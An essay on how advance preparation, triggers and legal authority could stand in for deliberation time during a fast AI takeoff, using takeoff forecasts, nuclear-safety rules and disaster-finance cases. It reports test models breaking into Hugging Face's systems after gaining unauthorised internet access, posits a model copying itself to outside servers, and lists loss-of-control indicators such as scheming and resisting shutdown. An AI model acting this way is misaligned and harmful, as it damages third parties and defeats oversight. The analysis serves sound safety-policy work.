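# Advance preparation as a substitute for deliberation time in short AI takeoff windows

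## What a short takeoff window is and what preparation could replace

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some forecasters think it would last months, others many years. The length matters because public institutions decide slowly, often for good reasons. They need time for *deliberation*, which means gathering evidence, hearing objections and weighing options before deciding. If AI improves very quickly, some dangers may leave too little time for this.

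One answer is to do part of the work beforehand. A government can decide how it will respond to a certain sign, give an official the legal power to act at once, practise the response, and build the teams and equipment. How far this can make up for missing time depends on how much time will be missing, and experts disagree widely about that.

### Two kinds of window

A *response window* is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the last moment when acting can still prevent the harm. It can shrink because the danger develops faster or because people notice it later. Even in a gradual takeoff, a company that has ten days to stop a problem but notices it after nine has only one day left to act.

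The takeoff as a whole is a window of months or years, and governments would have about that long to decide, say, whether to slow development. Single incidents during the takeoff open much shorter windows. If a monitoring team at an AI company finds a model copying itself to servers outside the company's control, someone has to decide within hours whether to cut the network connection, whom to warn and whether to shut the model down everywhere. That decision is just as urgent in a ten-year takeoff as in a one-year takeoff. In a fast takeoff, though, such incidents come closer together, and each may be of a new kind, so institutions learn less from one before they face the next.

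MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The compression is a problem because people do not speed up. If everything sped up equally, they note, history would follow the same course, only faster. They also compare the situation to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

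The missile crisis is an imperfect guide, though. People set the pace of a standoff between two governments, so faster technology alone would not have shortened the crisis to 31 hours. An incident in which the other party is software is not slowed in this way.

### How fast a takeoff could run

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument starts from growth rates in early 2025, when the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. At those rates, the number of AI "researchers" of fixed ability that the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by around 4%. Total research effort barely grows as long as AI contributes little of it. But if AI and human effort are equal, at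 one unit each, the total rises from 2 units to about 26 a year later.

The central assumption is that these trends last until AI matches human researchers and for some time afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can still grow about 10,000-fold before power supply and other limits stop them. They also expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than fields like drug development that depend on slow experiments.

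Forethought, which published their essay, has also released work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden on a narrower process, a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own software without any additional chips. The speed of takeoff then depends on whether each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 27 months when each takes 20% less time than the one before, and about 13 years when each takes 20% more. Researchers therefore get very different takeoffs from modest disagreements about how quickly new ideas become harder to find compared with how quickly AI becomes better at finding them. Davidson and Houlden estimate this quantity mainly from past reductions in the computing AI needs to reach the same performance. A simple model of Davidson's puts superintelligence about a year away if such an explosion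 takes place.

The most detailed public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. In the first, AI comes to do all of an AI company's coding. In the second, it matches the *research taste* of the best human researchers, meaning their skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI research runs without people and continues to superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The crucial assumption is how quickly research taste improves, because a fast takeoff usually requires that improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the model's results by judgement and gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a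 year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. In other simulations, the acceleration dies down and further progress has to wait for more chips.

In August 2026 the group revised the model to include the time companies need to train a new AI before they benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027 (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. If both arrive on that schedule, they will be less than a year apart.

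METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a slower forecast. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for the near-complete automation of AI research is late 2032. Even so, most of its simulations end with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

A planner can put little weight on any single date. In August, Lifland's median for automated coding alone was January 2030, and three months later he expected a harder milestone in 2027. He changed his forecast because of an outcome that had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive forecast. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Governments and companies might still choose to slow it down, which would lengthen the window.

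### Signs of pace in 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its view because METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic has also shared a graph of how the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that AI would be able to replace the whole human research staff in late 2027, without counting any further speed-up from the automation itself. Staff reports of their own productivity need more caution. METR (2026) cites estimates of about fourfold and about twofold productivity gains, and notes that the people who produced them attached strong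 warnings to both.

A different sign comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the company's own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

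Pretraining loss leaves out the later training that teaches models to reason and carry out tasks, so this result doesn't show that AI in general is improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although nearly three years of progress separate them. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the line bends because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of human research at once. If so, the jump is largely a one-time catch-up.

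Anthropic's acceleration may also have a cause other than AI-led research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anyone who attributes Anthropic's jump to AI-led research would have to explain why OpenAI had such a similar one before coding agents were good enough to produce it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this reading. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models drove that acceleration.

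The speed-up is well supported, but its cause is not, and the length of the window depends on the cause. A new training method would produce a one-time jump, whereas if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, progress should get faster each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so outsiders may struggle to tell which is happening.

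### The case for longer windows

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they deny that society will change as fast. They expect the effects of AI to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

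They also doubt that AI is close to running AI research by itself. Models have advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues still take self-improving AI seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

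Their case is strongest for harms that reach people through the economy, such as the loss of jobs. If a hospital or a bank takes five years to adopt a technology, regulators have that long to watch. The case is weaker for dangers that arise inside an AI company or on computer networks, where nobody has to adopt anything first. Organisational inertia also delays regulators as well as the effects of AI, and the same slowness leads MacAskill and Moorhouse to the opposite worry.

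### The argument for preparing, in premises

The case for advance preparation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. During a takeoff, some decisions about AI will fall due sooner than institutions can deliberate on them.
2. Institutions can do part of that deliberation earlier, before the danger appears.
3. Doing it earlier brings more benefit than harm, even though people then know less about the danger.
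4. So institutions should do that part now.

The argument from Kapoor and colleagues weakens premise 1, since long windows leave time for ordinary procedure. It does not refute the premise, which requires only that some decisions be urgent, and an incident lasting hours would force an urgent decision even in a slow takeoff. Another objection to premise 1 is that AI advisers will help institutions think faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such advisers might help a great deal, but reply that some challenges will arrive before trustworthy superintelligent advisers do, and that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit good decision-making. A third objection is that the world should slow AI down instead of preparing to react quickly. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But companies and governments would have to negotiate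 the terms of a slowdown before they needed it, so a slowdown also requires early deliberation.

Premise 2 fails if nobody can describe the danger well enough beforehand, or if the available measurements cannot show that it has arrived. It also fails if leaders drop their plans once a crisis begins, since early deliberation saves time only when people act on it. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because preparing sounds harmless. Some critics dispute it because they fear that false alarms will trigger prepared responses, or that the responses will do unintended damage. Others fear *lock-in*, in which an early rule becomes very hard to change.

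### Four forms of preparation

Several parts of deliberation take time, and each form of preparation saves time on a different one, as in the case of the model that copies itself to outside servers.

A *prepared decision* is a choice, made in advance, to do Y if X is observed. X is its *trigger*. For example, the company might have decided long ago to cut the network connection if copying is confirmed. It then doesn't have to argue over whether that step is too drastic, but someone still has to establish that copying has taken place. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a prepared decision on a much larger scale, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. AI companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor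 AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

*Standing authority* is a legal power, granted before an emergency, that lets an official act at once, with review afterwards. It saves the time a government would otherwise spend finding a legal basis or passing a new law. If the copies have reached another firm's data centre, a regulator with this power could order that firm to disconnect the machines the same day. The official must still judge whether using the power is wise, and may have only minutes to do so.

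*Rehearsal* means practising the decision with the people who would have to make it. It saves the hours a team would otherwise spend working out who calls whom and what the alarm means. It can also expose a bad plan before an emergency, when mistakes do less harm. METR's *Notes* describe a small example from March 2026, a tabletop exercise in which its researchers simulated having AI systems that could handle tasks of about 200 hours. The exercise explored what working with such systems would be like. A rehearsal for an emergency would add a deadline and include the officials with the power to act.

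*Prepared capacity* is an ability built in advance, such as monitoring, trained staff or backup systems, that does not commit anyone to a particular decision. Monitoring, unlike the other forms, lengthens the response window because it brings the first usable sign forward. Backup systems make switching a model off less disruptive, so officials can act on weaker evidence. Prepared capacity remains useful when nobody foresaw the danger, but people must still decide what to do under time pressure.

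## How the time needed to respond compares with the length of the window

A response comes in time if everything people have to do for it fits inside the response window. Six tasks take up time:

1. *Detecting*: someone who can act on the first usable sign notices it.
2. *Attributing*: investigators work out what is happening and which system or company is behind it.
3. *Deciding*: the people in charge choose a response.
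4. *Authorising*: they obtain the legal or organisational power to carry it out.
5. *Executing*: staff carry it out.
6. *Verifying*: staff check that it worked, while there is still time to try again.

The response time is at most the sum of the six. It can be shorter, because some tasks overlap: a company can disconnect a machine before it knows who attacked it. Ordinary deliberation happens during deciding and authorising, so it can last only as long as the other four tasks allow. Preparation is therefore necessary when

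**ordinary deliberation > response window − (detecting + attributing + executing + verifying)**

Suppose the window is ten days and the four tasks on the right take three. Officials then have seven days to decide and to obtain authority. That is enough if they normally need five days, but if they normally need fourteen, they will be late unless they did some of that work beforehand. If those four tasks take eleven days, the response will be too late even if officials decided in advance.

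A prepared decision shortens the time spent deciding, and also the time spent authorising if the people with the power to approve it have already done so. Standing authority shortens only authorising. Rehearsal mainly speeds up executing, though people who have faced a similar choice in an exercise may also decide faster. To shorten detecting, attributing or verifying, an institution needs prepared capacity, such as better monitoring or investigators on call.

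### How long ordinary deliberation takes

Legislatures can move quickly in a crisis. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the US Treasury asked Congress for the power to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. The Senate passed a revised version two days later, and the House approved it and President Bush signed it on 3 October, 13 days after the Treasury's request. This speed was partly due to preparation, since Treasury staff had sketched a similar plan in April. Carrying out the law took longer, and the first money reached banks only on 28 October. By then the Treasury had switched from buying mortgage assets to buying shares in the banks.

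A small group can decide faster. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. He took about four days of the thirteen-day crisis to settle on a naval blockade, around 20 October. He announced it on 22 October and put it into force two days later, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. On 16 October, most of the president's advisers had leaned towards an air strike, which fits Robert Kennedy's view that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

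The European Union's AI Act illustrates the ordinary pace. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations starting later. ChatGPT came out about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree, though this comparison fits the AI Act better than the bank rescue.

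Deliberation can therefore take four days, two weeks or more than three years, depending on who decides and how alarmed they are. Planners should be careful about counting on the faster speeds. Congress hurried in 2008 because a large bank had already failed and markets were falling in public view. It would be much easier to put off responding to a worrying measurement from inside an AI company.

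### The half-hour rule in nuclear reactors

Reactor engineers have had to decide how many minutes people need to respond to a fault. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically in any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, so that nobody needs to intervene during roughly the first half hour. The association of western European nuclear regulators has the same rule for reactors, and German reactor rules use the same figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

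ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for British inspectors, contains a calculation very close to the response-time sum. Timing starts when the control room first shows that the plant needs protection. The plant's owner must estimate cautiously how long operators will take to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan what to do. Even if the estimate is 12 minutes, the owner may not count on any operator action before minute 30. If the action itself takes 5 minutes, the operators finish at minute 35. Engineers separately calculate the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. The owner may rely on operators to start it if that moment is minute 50, but must automate the start if it is minute 20.

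The 30-minute figure exists because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and don't yet understand the situation. For the same reason, the design should prevent operators from switching off a safety system that is working correctly, although they may start one early. The figure did not come from timing operators, and ONR explains that any measured figure would vary by fault and plant.

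ONR allows exceptions where there is little to think about. A crane driver can respond to an alarm in much less than half an hour, because the driver is already engaged in the task and the right action is always to stop the crane.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the same problem in 1978 and reached a different answer after 22 years. NRC's *Item B-17* records an early analysis that assumed trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 attempts later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These assumptions had very large uncertainties, but they illustrate why engineers prefer automation in the first minutes.

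The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984 edition) is a standard for deciding which actions operators may perform and which need automatic protection. In 1995 NRC staff proposed to settle the issue by endorsing a later edition. The NRC's advisory committee advised against this because it could not review the standard's technical basis. In 2000 the staff closed the issue without new requirements, concluding that better training, plant-specific simulators and new emergency procedures had dealt with the safety concern. The NRC therefore relied partly on rehearsal, whereas British and other European regulators set a fixed time.

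The new procedures were *symptom-based*, meaning that operators respond to what their instruments show, such as a falling water level, without first working out which pipe has broken. This removes most of the time spent on attribution from the total response time. An AI company could similarly decide in advance to cut a network connection whenever a model sends out unexplained traffic, before anyone knows what the model is doing, though it would have to accept more false alarms.

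Estimates of how quickly people can respond also need evidence. One American nuclear plant changed its emergency cooling, which cut the time operators had to switch to another water supply after a small pipe break to 11.3 minutes. The NRC found in 1997 that the owner did not have enough evidence to justify the shorter time. An AI regulator that plans on responding within six hours should likewise have seen its staff respond that quickly.

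AI regulators can borrow the method used for reactors, but not the number. Engineers can model how fast a reactor overheats, so they know the last safe moment to act fairly well. Nobody can yet calculate that moment for a model that is copying itself to other computers. A reactor also has a known safe state, which is shutdown. Stopping an internal AI test is similarly simple, but shutting down a service that hospitals depend on could cause harm.

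### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is one of the few AI incidents with a detailed public timeline. That timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

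| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices models communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | The models regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
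| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the link |
| 20 July | OpenAI begins containment, connects its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the model family behind most of the activity |

Other accounts differ slightly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so on 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face...* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting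 it. Together, these two accounts imply that the attack ended on 15 July at the earliest, but by OpenAI's dates the compromise was over by 13 July.

Detection took up most of OpenAI's response time. Eight days passed between the first compromise of Hugging Face and the alert on 19 July. Attribution and the first containment measures took about one more day. Containment began in the first hours of 20 July, before OpenAI had established the connection with Hugging Face. Checking that everything was off took longer. OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

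A prepared decision that took effect on 19 July would have saved a few hours at most, and the intrusion had ended six days earlier. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the compromise, so the on-call staff had plenty of time, but the conclusion they reached turned out to be wrong. If OpenAI had decided beforehand that any such alert would stop the test, it would have stopped whatever the staff concluded. But a stop might only have postponed the problem. When OpenAI did intervene on 5 July, the models were back on the internet three days later.

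Detection isn't complete until the news reaches someone who can act on it. In May, more than six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, one team saw the models communicating without authorisation, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp the significance of that communication. The company accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

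Hugging Face's response to the incident illustrates prepared capacity. Its investigators used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. But they lost time at the start because the commercial models they tried first refused to handle material from an attack. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Because the intrusion ran over a weekend, the company has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

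Legal deadlines for reporting are long by comparison. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours. The Hugging Face incident may or may not meet either law's definition, but its dates can still be used to test the deadlines. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July under the New York limit and on 4 August under the 15-day one, both after the intrusion ended on 13 July. If staff had recognised the danger on 27 June, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, early enough for a regulator to step in, and the 15-day deadline on 12 July, the second day of the intrusion.

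Such reports can help regulators learn from an incident and warn other companies. But they arrive too late to stop an incident that lasts two days unless the company reports well before the deadline.

### One example at four window lengths

In the earlier example, an AI model copies itself to servers at another firm's data centre. A regulator wants to order that firm to disconnect the machines, but has no legal power to do so until the legislature passes a law. Suppose detecting the copies takes 4 hours, confirming what they are takes 10, disconnecting them takes 6 and checking for any that remain takes 4. These steps take 24 hours in total, not including any time spent deciding. The figures are invented, and they are optimistic compared with the Hugging Face incident.

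The length of the window depends on how quickly the copies could spread to machines that nobody can trace. A highly capable model might do this in an hour, while a weak one that can barely keep itself running might take years.

| Window | Time left for deciding and authorising | Would a law passed in 13 days be in time? |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | None (23 hours too few) | No |
| One week | 6 days | No |
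| Three months | About 89 days | Yes |
| Two years | About 729 days | Yes |

With a one-hour window, a prepared decision and standing authority would still leave the response 23 hours late. The other tasks must also take less time, which requires monitoring that detects copying within minutes and equipment that cuts the connection automatically. This is the reactor engineer's solution, and it also depends on a prepared decision, because someone must agree in advance to let software disconnect the machines.

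If the window is a week long, officials must already hold the legal power to act, because even the 2008 bank rescue took longer than that to pass Congress. Deciding in advance what to do is helpful but not necessary. Kennedy settled on a blockade of Cuba in less than six days, so officials who already have the power to act have time to gather evidence and hear objections.

Three months is enough for an emergency law, including one failed vote and the 25 days the Treasury then needed to pay out the first money. This assumes legislators start soon after the warning and treat it as an emergency. If they send the bill through ordinary procedure, even two years may not be enough, because the AI Act took more than three. A government that wants a full system of AI regulation in place for a two-year window must start work before the window opens.

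The necessity condition can also give a break-even point, which is the time needed for deliberation plus the time needed for everything else, here one day. For a small group that already has legal power and needs four days to decide, preparing the decision itself becomes necessary when the window is shorter than about five days. If the group first needs an emergency law, the break-even point is about two weeks. For ordinary legislation it is more than three years, which is longer than some forecasts give for the whole takeoff. Slower detection would raise all of these figures.

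Officials will rarely know during an incident how long the window is. If they expect to have three months and start drafting a law, but the copies become untraceable after a week, they will have lost the chance to act. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a shorter window than they expect.

### Making the window longer

Governments can also lengthen the window. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, outlined legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. After a company trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it would have to wait before using that model to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend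 it. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate that waiting 60 days for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months. Waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

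In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gets similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. His median estimates are that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, but the ranges are very wide. Lifland favours a longer wait, but thinks even Anthropic's 14 days would have some value as practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days plainly inadequate.

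Four months is a useful gain compared with an emergency law that took 13 days, but a small one compared with the AI Act, which took more than three years. It is also much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

The wait would give people more time to respond over the takeoff as a whole, but not to any single incident, because it would restrict only the use of a new model in research on future models. Companies could still run safety tests on the new model during those 60 to 90 days, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing that kind of test.

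## Choosing the signs that set off a prepared response

A prepared decision could have stopped OpenAI's test at the June security alert, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if someone had already chosen that alert as a trigger. Choosing triggers is difficult because one that comes too late saves no time, and people soon ignore one that goes off constantly.

### What a good trigger needs

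A good trigger has four properties:

1. People can observe it and agree that it has happened. "The forecast puts the river above 20.35 metres" passes this test. "The model has become dangerous" fails it, because people will argue about what it means.
2. It comes early enough. Staff must still have time to confirm the sign, carry out the response and check that it worked.
3. It is hard to game. Neither a company that would lose money from the response nor the AI model under test should be able to keep the measurement below the line.
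4. It leads to one named action. If the plan tells officials only to "consider further measures", they have to deliberate after the alarm, when time is short.

How early a sign needs to appear depends on how long the response takes. Cutting a network connection takes minutes, so an hour's warning may be enough. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a foreign intelligence service takes long preparation, so the trigger has to come well before anyone tries to steal them.

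Some signs precede harm, such as a flood forecast or a test result showing that a model could help build a weapon. Forecasts can be wrong, so anyone who acts on them must accept some false alarms. Other signs record harm that has already begun. A death toll, for example, is harder to dispute than a forecast, but it arrives late. Two schemes for paying emergency aid in 2020 show how much the choice between these kinds of sign matters.

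### Pandemic insurance that paid late

Money to fight the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa arrived slowly, so the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to pay the world's poorest countries quickly in the next large outbreak. Most of its funds came from insurance. In 2017 the bank sold *pandemic bonds*, whose buyers earned interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met fixed criteria. The bonds and similar contracts called swaps could together pay out up to $425 million.

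The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the criteria for a coronavirus:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the bank;
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of cases;
- cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

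China reported the new disease on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ran until 24 March 2020. Cases first met the growth criterion on 31 March, but the calculation also needed the following week's data. The report confirming the result was dated 16 April. The facility's steering body allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on 27 April, and all the money had reached them by 30 September, nine months after China's report.

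Much of this delay was part of the design. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum wait at 14 weeks, even if every country reported its cases promptly. It also cites estimates of what an effective response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak would have cost: $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. A fixed payment therefore achieves much less if it comes a few months late.

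The criteria also produced a missed alarm. By late July 2019, Ebola had killed about 1,700 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the insurance paid nothing because no second country had recorded 20 deaths. The facility's smaller cash fund, which its steering body could release by a simple decision, paid $50 million for the same outbreak. Its transfers took only days after approval, so in this case human judgement was faster than the fixed criteria.

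In its defence, the World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported COVID-19 cases when the insurance paid out. But countries that test few people also report few cases, so the figure may be low mainly because these countries did little testing.

The criteria were so strict that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met them, according to *Consider inequality*, a commentary on the coronavirus epidemic. One explanation, which Tacheva and colleagues take from the campaign group Global Health Advocates, is that the bonds had to attract investors, who lose money when a payment is made. An AI company that writes its own triggers has a similar interest in strict ones, because meeting them brings costs and delays.

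### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

In July 2020, UN agencies used forecasts to release aid before a flood on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. They had agreed beforehand which forecast would release the money, who would receive it and which fund would pay. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe a plan with two triggers:

| Trigger | Forecast | Date met | What it started |
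|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | A chance above 50% that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days, about ten days ahead | 4 July | Phone calls to check households' details |
| Activation | A water level of 20.35 metres, which is 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, about five days ahead | 11 July | Cash payments |

The World Food Programme sent the first payments on 14 July 2020, about 72 hours after the activation trigger and three days before the forecast peak at the main gauging station. More than half of the 23,434 households in the scheme were paid that day. The last payments went out on 30 July, after the main peak, but the flood peaked at different times in different villages, and households had the cash an average of seven days before their local peak. In 2019, comparable aid arrived 100 days after the peak. Anticipation Hub's *Generating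 evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* calls the 2020 payment the fastest in the UN emergency fund's history.

Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food. Households that received the cash were more likely to move people and livestock to safety and to buy food in advance, and they lost fewer possessions. They were 62% less likely to report afterwards that they had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction.

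Pople and colleagues compared the recipients with households on the same aid lists that missed out because they had no working account with the programme's only mobile-payment company. This wasn't a randomised trial, and although the two groups were similar in most of the ways the researchers could check, there was no data on their earlier income or wealth. The main comparison is also between early cash and no cash, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of paying early. The best evidence that speed mattered is that the benefits appeared before aid would normally have arrived. Part of the effect may have come from the payment acting as a flood warning.

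The readiness trigger is the most useful part of this design for AI. It gave staff a week to do the slow work, at little cost if the flood never came, so that only the payments had to wait for the activation trigger. Preparation was still incomplete. Staff reached 38,000 households by phone but paid only 23,434 of them, partly because staff had no time to sign up a second payment company.

### Incidents and warning signs in AI

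The AI equivalent of a death toll is an *incident*, such as a break-in by a model or the loss of a company's data. An incident is fairly easy to observe and hard to deny, and a small one can warn of a larger one. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face break-in. Early in 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies after it spread quickly and raised data security concerns. But if the first serious incident is catastrophic, a trigger based on incidents will come too late.

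Some researchers therefore look for behaviour that might precede a *loss of control*, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which distinguish an *indicator*, a behaviour that would signal danger, from an *indication*, documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. The institute proposes seven indicators:

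- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend;
- manipulating people;
- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training;
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time.

All seven signs have already appeared in experiments and in deployed products, so the mere presence of one cannot serve as a trigger. The institute instead grades the evidence from Level 0 to Level 5. Behaviour seen only in research is Level 1, isolated cases in deployed products are Level 2, and a consistent pattern across products is Level 3. Level 4 includes widespread cases and measurable harm, and Level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work.

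This scale is useful if people lose control of AI gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects. In a fast takeoff, a new model might go from Level 2 to Level 5 before anyone has agreed that it reached Level 3. The levels can also be hard to apply. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, which suggests Level 1, but they did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. The scale doesn't yet name a response for each level, so officials would still have to choose one. The institute plans to publish ways to reduce the risk at a later date.

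### Karnofsky's tripwire capabilities

Capability tests offer an earlier sign, because a model can have a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out commitments under which a company whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay development or release if necessary. Karnofsky calls X a *tripwire capability*. He wrote the paper at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

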